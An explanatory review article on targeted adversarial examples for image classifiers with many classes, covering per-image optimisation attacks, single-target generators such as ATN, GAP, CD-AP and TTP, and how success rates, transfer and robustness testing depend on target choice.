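# Targeted adversarial examples for image classifiers with many classes

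## What a targeted adversarial example is, and what changes with a thousand classes

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label. In a targeted adversarial example, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand. For example, the classifier must label a photograph of a dog as a viaduct, and no other wrong label counts. Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples for deep neural networks in 2013. Much of the later work on targeted attacks uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard classification task has 1,000 classes. With that many classes, a method that works well for one target class may still take too much computation to run for all of them.

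### Classifiers, budgets and victims

A classifier with K classes takes an image x and computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which people usually read as probabilities. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the largest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so an attacker can work with either the logits or the probabilities. The image is a list of brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Inception-v3, which many of the experiments use, takes 299 by 299 pixels in three colour channels, or 268,203 values.

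Let y be the true class of x and t some other class. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) write targeted and untargeted attacks as the same problem of finding an image x′ close to x such that C(x′) falls in a success set. This set is {t} for a targeted attack and every label except y for an untargeted one. An untargeted attack therefore succeeds when any wrong logit exceeds that of the true class, whereas a targeted attack needs the logit of t to exceed all K − 1 others.

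Two measures of how close x′ is to x are common. The l-infinity norm of x′ − x is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change an experiment allows. On ImageNet it is usually 16/255 in the l-infinity norm, so each pixel may change by up to 16 brightness levels in each colour channel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

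The attacker computes the perturbation using a surrogate model, whose weights the attacker has, and then gives the perturbed image to the victim model. In a white-box attack, these are the same model. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the victim's weights and may instead rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made on one network to work on another. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count a transfer as targeted only if both the surrogate and the victim output t for the perturbed image. (They call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.) If the victim outputs a class that is neither t nor the correct one, the transfer is only untargeted. The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim assigns to t.

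### Why one particular wrong class is harder to reach

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted change. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a way of attacking every target in turn and keeping the closest result that needs less computation but is often less accurate. They had full access to the network and measured the difference on 1,000 images that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. The "least likely" target is the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability on the original image.

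| White-box attack on Inception-v3 | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean l2 change, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Success, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success, repeated gradient steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Success, a single gradient step | 100% | 2% | 0% |

A random target requires three times the change of an untargeted attack, and the least likely target about seven times. Both changes are still tiny. An l2 change of 2.22 spread over 268,203 values is a root-mean-square shift of about one brightness level out of 255. The single gradient step, a fast method that moves every value once by the same amount, fails on these targets. The other attacks find perturbations for the same targets on nearly every image, so the single step fails because its search is too crude.

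Untargeted attacks are also easier than targeted ones on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, took 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly, made adversarial examples on each network and recorded the wrong labels that the other networks gave. For about 71% of the examples that transferred, the wrong label had already been among the top five predictions for the unaltered image. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, and 84.6% of the adversarial examples made from canine images were classified as another canine, whereas a wrong label drawn at random would be canine about 13% of the time. One of the two attacks had a perturbation limit of 38/255, more than twice the usual one, so a weak attack does not explain these mistakes. An untargeted test counts confusing two brown dogs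 as a full success, although that result would be of little use to an attacker.

### Counting targets

In a ten-class task such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each image has 9 possible targets, and there are 90 ordered pairs of a true class and a target class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which gives 999 possible targets per image and 999,000 ordered pairs. A victim model that picked labels uniformly at random would output the target 0.1% of the time. A targeted success rate of 2% is poor for an attacker, but it is twenty times that baseline.

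In practice, however, mistakes are not spread evenly over the classes. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that passes images through a small convolutional filter. On a ResNet classifier, 39.1% of the successful examples were classified as "window screen" when the filter was constrained to stay close to the original image. With a looser constraint, the most common class was "swing", at 20.1%, and the two top-five lists shared no classes. A success rate well above 0.1% may therefore owe little to targeting if the target is a class that damaged images tend to fall into anyway. This is hard to notice when only one or two targets are tested.

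The number of classes also determines how long a complete test takes. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, timed a per-image attack with 300 gradient steps at roughly 3.9 seconds per image on Inception-v3. At that speed, attacking a single image with all 999 targets would take about 65 minutes, and doing the same for 1,000 images would take about 45 days of continuous computing. Parallel hardware would shorten the time but not reduce the total computation. For the same reason, Carlini and Wagner had earlier sampled 100 ImageNet classes instead of trying them all when they estimated the easiest and hardest targets.

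### Existence, cost and transfer

Claims about targeted attacks often mix three questions that have different answers. The first is whether any perturbation within the budget can make the classifier output the chosen class. The second is how much computing time it takes to produce that perturbation, and how many models the attacker must train and store. The third is whether the perturbation still produces the chosen class on a model the attacker has never seen.

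There is strong evidence that targeted adversarial examples exist for ordinary, undefended classifiers. Besides the Inception-v3 results, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports white-box attacks on 18 ImageNet models in which two different methods reached close to 100% success even for the least likely class. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changes the number of input values but keeps the subject matter the same. Targeted attacks were easier on larger images, and the extra change they needed compared with untargeted attacks was smaller.

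The reason for this is less clear. The usual explanation is concentration of measure. In a space of very many dimensions, most points lie close to any region that fills a sizeable part of the space, so a short step reaches it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend this argument to smaller target regions, under assumptions about the number of classes and the volume each one occupies. But the argument also requires the images of a class to spread smoothly through the space, and they found the opposite in their own data. Each class occupies a region whose relative volume shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. They leave open whether geometry or network architecture is responsible. Their experiments support the claim better than the theory does. They also distinguish the average over pairs of classes from the worst pair, since a few transitions can need much larger changes even when the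 average gap is small.

Targeted attacks have had the most trouble transferring from one network to another. Yang and colleagues measured how often the same perturbations caused any error and how often they produced the target label, using 50,000 ImageNet images, the target "sea lion" and a budget of 10/255. Perturbations made on VGG-16 caused that network to label 83.5% of the images "sea lion". On ResNet-152, they caused errors on about 35% of the images but produced "sea lion" on only 0.14%, close to the 0.1% expected from uniform guessing. Perturbations made on ResNet-152 produced "sea lion" on 29.8% of the images when tested on VGG-16. The targeted success rate can thus depend heavily on the choice of surrogate and victim, even when the method, target and budget are the same.

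### What a generator is

Per-image optimisation is one of two broad ways to compute a perturbation. The attacker starts from the image, computes how the surrogate's loss for class t changes with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. This needs no preparation before the attack, but the attacker must repeat the whole computation for each new image.

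A generator is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation in one forward pass. To train it, the attacker adds its perturbations to images from a training set, feeds the results to the surrogate and measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from the target class. The attacker then adjusts the generator's weights to reduce that error, keeping the surrogate's weights fixed. After many rounds, the generator can produce perturbations for new images without further optimisation. Yang and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per image for their generator, C-GSP, compared with the 3.9 seconds for per-image optimisation. At that rate, the 45 days above would shrink to a little over four hours, plus training time.

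The amount of training depends on how many classes one generator can cover. A single-target generator covers one class, so an attacker who wants to target every ImageNet class has to train and store 1,000 of them. Yang and colleagues left such generators out of their own 1,000-class comparison for this reason. A multi-target generator takes the target as an additional input, called the class condition, and covers many classes with one set of weights. The condition may be a plain label vector or a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. An arbitrary-target generator takes its condition from an example image of the target, so it can target unknown classes, those not used in its training, as well as known ones.

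### Why testers want every class

People who test classifiers also care about coverage, because they want to measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. No practical attack is sure to find that perturbation, so a measured figure is only an upper bound. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, warn that a weak search may give "a false sense of security". An ordinary untargeted search moves towards whichever wrong class looks most promising from its starting point, and it can hit the edge of the budget before reaching that class, even when it could have reached another wrong class in a different direction. Their method, MultiTargeted, restarts the search once for each wrong class and pushes towards that class alone.

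In a million simulated trials with random linear classifiers of three classes, the ordinary search with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attack could flip, and MultiTargeted succeeded on all of them. Gowal and colleagues prove that for linear models and convex budgets, one restart per wrong class always finds the best perturbation. On ImageNet that means 999 restarts, so they also try targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Targeting even two such classes gave a stronger attack than the ordinary search for the same amount of computing. A ResNet-152 with extra noise-removing layers looked more robust than the standard version under the ordinary search, but about equally robust when tested this way. On an MNIST model whose outputs vary less smoothly, however, the ordinary search did slightly better.

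Testing a shortlist of likely classes may be enough to show that a classifier can fail, but it cannot establish that the classifier is safe from being steered to a particular class. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, cite the view that accuracy under targeted attack is the more meaningful measure on ImageNet, which is reasonable given how many untargeted errors are between breeds of dog. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reply that, for a defence, withstanding attacks with randomly chosen targets is a weaker guarantee than withstanding untargeted attacks. They also reduced the defence's accuracy under targeted attack from a claimed 27.9% to 0.6%. However, they used more gradient steps, not more targets, and they attacked publicly released models that Kannan and colleagues said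 were not the ones behind the original figure.

The choice of target classes can by itself distort an average success rate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) lists success rates for five target classes, using an attack built with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. Against a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the attack reached 95.3% for "bicycle" and 14.6% for "road". "Road" was also the hardest of the five targets on each of the four other models attacked. The paper's explanation is that some classes depend on colours or other coarse features that a small perturbation cannot easily imitate. On the ResNet, the mean over the five classes is about 69%, but it rises to 82.5% if "road" is left out.

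## 2013 to 2017: optimising each image separately

The first targeted attacks solved a separate optimisation problem for each image. By 2016 this approach almost always worked when the attacker had the network's weights.

### The closest image with the chosen label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation δ that turns an image x into a member of class t:

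minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The limits of 0 and 1, known as a box constraint, keep the result a valid image. The condition on the label is harder to handle. C(x + δ) jumps from one label to another, and most small changes to δ do not affect it at all, so there is no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

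minimise c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t), where J(x, t) = −log p_t(x).

J is the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises. It is large when the network gives class t a low probability and near zero when the network is confident of t. The constant c sets how much the size of the perturbation counts. For each value of c they ran L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves, and they searched over c for an image close to the original that the network labelled t. The answer is approximate because the method is exact only when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and a neural network's loss is not.

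"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the search succeeded on every sample tried, for networks trained on MNIST, ImageNet and YouTube images. In the paper's best-known demonstration, an early ImageNet network called AlexNet labelled every perturbed image "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255 if this is the root-mean-square measure used for MNIST. Because the demonstration used only one target, it is little evidence of how well the search works for other classes. The paper also tested MNIST examples made for one model on other models, which caused error rates between 2% and 87.1%. These rates count any error, and the paper did not check whether the second model gave the same wrong label as the first.

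### Why such small changes are enough

A linear classifier shows how changes that are tiny for each pixel can add up. In such a classifier, the logit of class i is wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights, one for each input value. The margin of the target over the true class is

z_t − z_y = (w_t − w_y)·x + b_t − b_y.

If each value can change by at most ε, the attacker increases the margin most by adding ε to every value whose weight is larger for t than for y and subtracting ε from the rest. The margin then grows by ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences.

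Take an invented example. The image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 input values, and the weights of the two classes differ by 0.001 on average. With ε = 16/255, the margin shifts by 150,528 × 0.001 × 16/255, or about 9.4 logits. That multiplies the odds of t against y by more than 12,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weight differences have the same magnitude, raising or lowering each value at random typically moves the margin by only about 0.02 logits. (The example ignores values that are already near 0 or 1 and cannot move the full distance.)

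Real linear classifiers behave in much the same way. Szegedy and colleagues trained several models on MNIST and measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy to zero. A linear classifier with little regularisation needed 0.062, while two networks with hidden layers needed 0.058 and 0.065. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, still left 51% of the images correctly labelled. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also points out that linear classifiers have adversarial examples, although people often took these for a flaw of deep networks.

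A targeted attack succeeds only if the target class t scores higher than every other class, not just the true class y. A perturbation that raises t's score relative to y's may raise a third class's score even more.

### Gradient steps towards a target

The fast gradient sign method applies the linear reasoning to a deep network by treating the loss as if it were linear near x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the targeted version:

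x′ = x − ε sign(∇J(x, t)).

Here ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attacker computes it once and moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the loss for t. For a linear classifier, this gradient equals the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weight lists, minus w_t. At the start the true class has most of the probability, so the step mainly raises t's score relative to y's. A single step cannot change direction if a third class gains the highest score along the way. In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the image moves. This helps explain why, in Carlini and Wagner's test, the single step almost never reached the target while repeated steps nearly always did.

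The repeated form comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α sign(∇J(xₖ, t))).

After each step, Clip returns every value to within ε of the original and to the valid brightness range. The step size α is one brightness level, and the number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of ε = 16 gives 20 steps, enough to reach the edge of the budget and make a few corrections. Later papers usually call this kind of clipped update projected gradient descent, or PGD.

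Kurakin and colleagues set t to the least likely class, to avoid the confusions between similar dog breeds that untargeted attacks often produce on ImageNet. For a picture of a dog, the least likely class might be an aeroplane. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares both kinds of update to training. The untargeted update raises the loss on the correct label, which partly undoes training, whereas the targeted update lowers the loss on class t, as if training the model on the image with that false label.

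The targeted version also caused more errors of any kind. At a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 25.9% for an ordinary Inception-v3 under the repeated untargeted attack and 0.7% under the repeated least-likely-class attack. Their reported misclassification rate of more than 99% includes errors of any kind, and they did not report how often the network output the least likely class itself. Carlini and Wagner's later figure of 98% for that class counts only target hits, but they let the budget grow until the attack worked.

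Kurakin and colleagues then trained a network on single-step examples. Its accuracy on such examples at a budget of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, but taking repeated steps still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. The training had made the network resistant to one crude search method but left most of the harmful perturbations in place.

### Carlini and Wagner's margin

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem of finding the smallest change and asked which penalty works best. They wanted a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs t, so that they could minimise

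‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ).

In this version c multiplies the penalty f, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the target. They compared seven candidates for f on MNIST. Two of them took the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, with negative values set to zero, but one used logits as the scores and the other used probabilities. With logits, the search succeeded on every image. With probabilities, it succeeded on 44% of images for a random target and 18% for the hardest target. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but its changes for a random target were about 25% larger than those with logits.

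The trouble with probabilities is that the softmax is almost flat when t is far behind. For one objective, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is then far too large near the end, and the search rushes towards the target without keeping the change small. Logits change much more evenly along the way. (Researchers who worked on transfer after 2020 came back to the choice between logits and cross-entropy.)

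Their final objective is

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ).

With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the logit for t equals the highest logit among the other classes. With κ = 20, it keeps falling until the logit for t is 20 higher, which gives a more confident wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to look for the smallest change and suggested using confident examples to test transfer to a defended network.

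To satisfy the box constraint, they wrote the perturbed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w instead of the pixels. They then rounded the result to whole brightness levels, since an image file cannot store anything finer. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, so where necessary they repaired it by changing one value at a time, and they measured success only after this step. This method takes much more computation than the gradient-sign methods. When they compared objectives, they used 200,000 gradient steps for each image and target (10,000 for each of 20 values of c), whereas Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps.

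Because MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, have only ten classes each, Carlini and Wagner could target all nine wrong classes for each of 1,000 images. They reported the easiest target as the best case, a random target as the average case and the hardest target as the worst case. The attack had a 100% success rate in all three cases. The hardest target needed an l2 change 1.9 times as large as the easiest on MNIST and three times as large on CIFAR-10.

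Defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's outputs extremely confident, had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the distilled network's logits were roughly a hundred times larger than usual, so the softmax gradients were often too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The earlier attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, even though perturbations to the target existed. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the logits directly and succeeded on every image, as it had on networks trained without distillation.

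### Momentum

All these attacks compute the gradient on one network, and a search that fits that network closely may not work on another. Kurakin and colleagues found that repeated steps transferred somewhat less well than single steps, even though they were much stronger on the surrogate. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tried to keep the strength of repeated steps and improve their transfer. Their method, MI-FGSM (the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), keeps a running sum of past gradients. In its targeted form, starting from g₀ = 0, it computes

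gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇J(xₖ, t) / ‖∇J(xₖ, t)‖₁,

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α sign(gₖ₊₁)).

Dividing by the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, gives each new gradient the same overall size. The decay factor μ sets how much the older gradients count. With μ = 0 the method is the same as the ordinary repeated attack, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Directions that appear in many steps build up and affect the sum more than those that appear in only one. The hope is that these persistent directions depend less on the details of one network.

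Momentum matters mainly for transfer. In the white-box setting, Carlini and Wagner got results of the same quality from gradient descent with and without momentum. Momentum helped untargeted transfer much more than targeted transfer, which stayed weak until researchers changed the loss and the number of steps. Dong and colleagues also attacked several surrogates at once. Gu and colleagues note that this improves transfer but requires more computation.

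### Can every class be reached?

A successful attack proves that a given image can be altered to get the target label, while a failed attack leaves the question open. On Inception-v3, Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack succeeded on every image. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the least likely class, or about 1.5 and 2.6 brightness levels, well below the usual limit of 16. They also write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any desired label, but that allows a change of only one level, which is less than their own averages.

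Researchers don't need to sample class pairs when a dataset has few classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked every ordered pair of classes in datasets with 10, 15 and 30 classes and found none that was practically unattainable. The 30-class dataset has 870 ordered pairs, compared with 999,000 for ImageNet.

Theory can help with the pairs that nobody has tested. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) asked how many input values an attacker must change if each may change by any amount. For a network with K classes, they found that the number is about K, regardless of the network's depth. They studied networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and acts as a linear function within each one.

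Their argument starts with an image x and any image y from the target class. As the input moves in a straight line from x to y, the network's K outputs trace a path. The attacker then tries to follow the same path of outputs by changing only K of the input values of x and keeping the rest fixed. Within one region this means solving K linear equations in K unknowns, which almost always has a solution. Each time the path enters a new region, the attacker solves the new equations. At the end, the altered x gives exactly the same outputs as y, and therefore the same label. It differs from the original x in at most K input values, even if the attacker has adjusted those values thousands of times.

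Sometimes the solution on one side of a boundary leads back to it, and the attacker gets stuck. One extra free value avoids this, so the attacker needs K + 1. Shamir and colleagues tested the prediction on a small MNIST network with one hidden layer. The attack failed with 10 of the 784 pixels free, but with 11 it could turn a "7" into any other digit. It used the same 11 pixels for every target digit, although many individual runs did not reach the target.

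For 1,000 classes, K + 1 is 1,001 values, or less than 0.4% of the inputs of Inception-v3. But this figure may not hold for a real attack, because the calculation needs unlimited precision and allows the changed values to be any real numbers, including ones far outside the brightness range. Shamir and colleagues also could not rule out that the path takes ever smaller steps and never reaches the target class. The argument works only when a change is measured by the number of values altered. Under the l2 or l-infinity norm, thousands of adjustments can add up to a large change, so the result does not show that a target class can be reached by changing each value by at most 16/255.

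Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tried to change as few pixels as possible while keeping their brightness valid, gives some idea of the difference. On Inception-v3, it changed an average of 410 pixels for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class. Each pixel has three values, so these averages correspond to at most 1,230 values, which is close to the prediction, and at most 15,600. The search is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible set of pixels, so it may account for some of the excess.

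The theorem of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues does concern l2 distance, and it asks how much further an attacker must go to reach one particular class. Suppose that each class's decision region, the set of inputs to which the classifier gives that label, fills at least a fraction V₀ of the space of possible images. The extra distance that the proof needs for a fixed target is then about

√(ln(1/V₀) / π).

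If ten classes share the space equally, this extra distance is 0.86. For 1,000 classes it is 1.48, so multiplying the number of classes by 100 less than doubles it. The distance also stays the same as images get larger, so it becomes a smaller part of the change that a given mean squared error allows. This holds only if V₀ does not depend on the number of input values. If the smallest region shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows, the extra distance grows as fast as the allowed change, and the advantage disappears. Nobody has measured the volumes of these regions for an ImageNet classifier. The theorem also requires an upper limit on how densely the images of a class cluster. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put their measured clustering into the corresponding untargeted formula, they got a negative, and therefore uninformative, lower bound on the probability of an adversarial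 example.

Their measurements are more informative. They compared the mean squared error needed for 90% of attacks to succeed with and without a fixed target, using their most robust model at each image size.

| Targeted error divided by untargeted error | Average target, 64 × 64 | Average target, 400 × 400 | Hardest target, 64 × 64 | Hardest target, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 15 classes | 3.82 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 3.15 |
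| Food-30, 30 classes | 3.56 | 2.63 | 5.46 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, 10 classes | 3.46 | 3.90 | 6.46 | 6.48 |

The ratio fell with image size on two of the three datasets, although the absolute gap shrank on all three. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the ratios are less reliable when the perturbations are extremely small.

These ratios compare squared changes. Measured as distance, an average target needed 1.5 to 2 times the change of an untargeted attack at all the image sizes they tried. Carlini and Wagner's ratios on ImageNet were larger, but the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. The larger ratios do not necessarily mean that ImageNet's targets are far from the original image, since its many similar classes make untargeted attacks unusually easy.

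### A different target for each image

In 2017, Google Brain organised a competition at the NeurIPS conference with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. In the targeted track, the organisers assigned a target class to each image, so teams could not choose easy targets. Teams submitted programs that had to perturb each image within a limit of between 4 and 16 brightness levels. The organisers ran the perturbed images through other teams' defences, and an attack scored whenever a defence output the assigned class. The attackers did not have the defences' weights, so the track measured targeted transfer. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks using momentum and several surrogates.

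Using one target per image covers only one in 999 of the possible image-target pairs, but it spreads the test over many classes, unlike the ostrich demonstration. The format also suits per-image optimisation, because changing the target class only requires changing t in the loss.

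## 2017 to 2021: one generator for each target class

Per-image optimisation repeats the whole search for each new image, even after thousands of searches for the same target class. From 2017, researchers trained generators instead, which moved most of this computation into training. The first generators covered one target class each, so every further class needed another network.

### How a single-target generator learns

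The attacker chooses the target class t before training and keeps it fixed. Let G be the generator and θ its weights. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average, over many images x, of

J(x′, t), where x′ = P(x, G(x)).

J is the same cross-entropy loss as in the per-image attacks, computed on a frozen surrogate. P is the projection that turns the generator's output into an image within the budget. Per-image optimisation uses the gradient of J to change the pixels. Generator training backpropagates this gradient through the projection and the generator to update θ instead, so what the generator learns from one image can help with the others.

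The training images need no labels, since the loss depends only on the target class t. After training, the attacker can discard the surrogate and run the generator alone. Gu and colleagues class these networks as unconditional generators, which have no input that selects the target.

### ATN and GAP

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained one network, or ATN, for each target. Their loss has two parts:

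β·d(x′, x) + d(f(x′), r(f(x), t)).

Here d is the l2 distance and f(x) is the surrogate's list of probabilities for x. The function r raises the probability of t to 1.5 times the highest one, then rescales the list to sum to one. The other classes keep their order. If the surrogate ranks a handwritten 3 as 3, 8, 5 and so on, the ATN for 7 should produce an image that the surrogate ranks as 7, 3, 8, 5. Baluja and Fischer expected that keeping the rest of the ranking would also keep the image closer to the original.

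An ATN sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. The constant β only penalises large changes, so lowering it raises the success rate but makes the perturbation more visible. On MNIST, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average success rate of one design from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits became harder to recognise.

Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 MNIST images through ten ATNs, one for each target class, to check how many targets each image could reach. The networks' average success rate was 82.5%, but only 283 of the images reached all ten targets. The other 717 failed for at least one class.

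On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer trained five network designs for each of four targets, 20 networks in all. Three designs redrew the whole image, and their success rates ranged from 56.6% to 92.1%. The other two added a perturbation to the original image and reached between 43.2% and 85.6% for "binoculars", "soccer ball" and "zebra", but at most 0.2% for "volcano". This is surprising because "volcano" was the only target they had used to tune the training settings. Someone who trained a network for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have to check every one for such failures.

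In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) kept every change made by their generator, GAP, within a fixed limit ε. They did this by multiplying the whole perturbation by min(1, ε/m), where m is the largest change in the generator's output. In a white-box attack on Inception-v3 with ε = 10/255, GAP had an average success rate of 89.1% over ten randomly chosen target classes. They tested transfer only for untargeted attacks.

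Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, later trained both kinds of generator for a fixed ImageNet target and tested them on other networks. They limited the l2 change to a root-mean-square shift of ten brightness levels. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, GAP reached 99.9% on VGG-16, 70.8% on the closely related VGG-19 and 0.5% on ResNet-152. The ATN reached 88.2%, 55.7% and 0.15% on the same networks. Replacing per-image search with a generator did not by itself solve the transfer problem.

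### CD-AP

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) introduced CD-AP, which some later papers call CDA. Its generator outputs a complete image, and the projection clips every value that differs from the original by more than ε. Unlike GAP's rescaling, clipping doesn't change values already within the budget.

The paper is best known for its relativistic loss, which compares the surrogate's outputs for the perturbed and original images. In an untargeted test with a generator trained on paintings, this loss raised the share of ImageNet images whose VGG-16 label changed from 79.2% to 87.0%. The training images therefore did not have to resemble the images under attack.

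Gu and colleagues describe the relativistic loss as a way to improve targeted transfer as well. However, the targeted loss printed in the paper is

J(x′, t) + J(x, y).

The second term measures how well the surrogate labels the original image. Neither that image nor the frozen surrogate depends on θ, so the term is constant and doesn't affect training. The remaining term is ordinary cross-entropy. GAP uses the same loss except for a logarithm, which changes the size of the gradient. If CD-AP's targeted attacks transfer better than GAP's, the reason is probably some other difference, such as the clipping.

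### TTP: imitating images of the target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues argued in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) that cross-entropy was part of the problem. It rewards a generator for moving images across the surrogate's decision boundary into the region labeled t, but that boundary may be elsewhere for another network. Their method, TTP, also uses real images of the target class, and trains the generator to make the surrogate respond to perturbed images as it does to the real ones.

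Each training step uses a batch of ordinary images and a batch of target images. TTP makes an altered copy of each ordinary image by rotating, cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The generator perturbs both versions, and the projection smooths the results slightly and clips them to the budget. The surrogate then processes the two perturbed batches and the target batch.

The global loss compares the surrogate's outputs for the perturbed images and the target images. Let p be the softmax of the outputs for a perturbed image and q the softmax of the outputs for a target image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

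KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical, but KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ, so TTP adds the two. It averages this sum over the batch, pairing each perturbed image with a randomly drawn target image, and does the same for the altered copies. Unlike cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of t, the global loss depends on the whole list. If photographs of fire trucks usually get some probability for other vehicles, the perturbed images should too.

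The neighbourhood loss compares the similarities among target images with those among perturbed images in each batch. TTP computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction, between the surrogate's outputs for every pair of target images. It does the same for every pairing of a perturbed ordinary image with a perturbed altered copy. This gives two tables of similarities. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the loss is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, here between the two tables. Without this term, the perturbed images could match the target class on average but have different similarities to one another. The full loss is the sum of the two global terms and the neighbourhood term.

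Naseer and colleagues tested TTP on ten target classes with a budget of 16/255. For each target, they perturbed the 49,950 ImageNet validation images from the other 999 classes. The victim in the table below is WideResNet-50-2, a wider version of ResNet-50. VGG19-BN is VGG-19 with extra normalisation layers.

| Surrogate and number of targets | Best per-image attack tested | GAP | CD-AP | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
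| VGG19-BN, 10 targets | 2.01% | 7.78% | 8.35% | 32.63% |
| DenseNet-121, 10 targets | 8.50% | 34.79% | 46.01% | 56.80% |
| ResNet-50, 10 targets | 15.10% | 61.82% | 69.27% | 78.25% |
| ResNet-50, 100 targets | not tested | 49.65% | 51.23% | 74.61% |

TTP's 32.63% is about four times CD-AP's result. All three generators reached roughly 98% on VGG19-BN, so TTP's advantage is almost entirely in transfer. But the choice of surrogate matters just as much, since GAP with ResNet-50 transferred nearly twice as well as TTP with VGG19-BN.

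For the 100-target test, Naseer and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes into 100 groups of ten and drew one target at random from each. TTP scored less than four percentage points lower than on the ten-target test, whereas CD-AP scored 18 points lower. The original ten targets had overstated how well the older generators perform on a broader selection.

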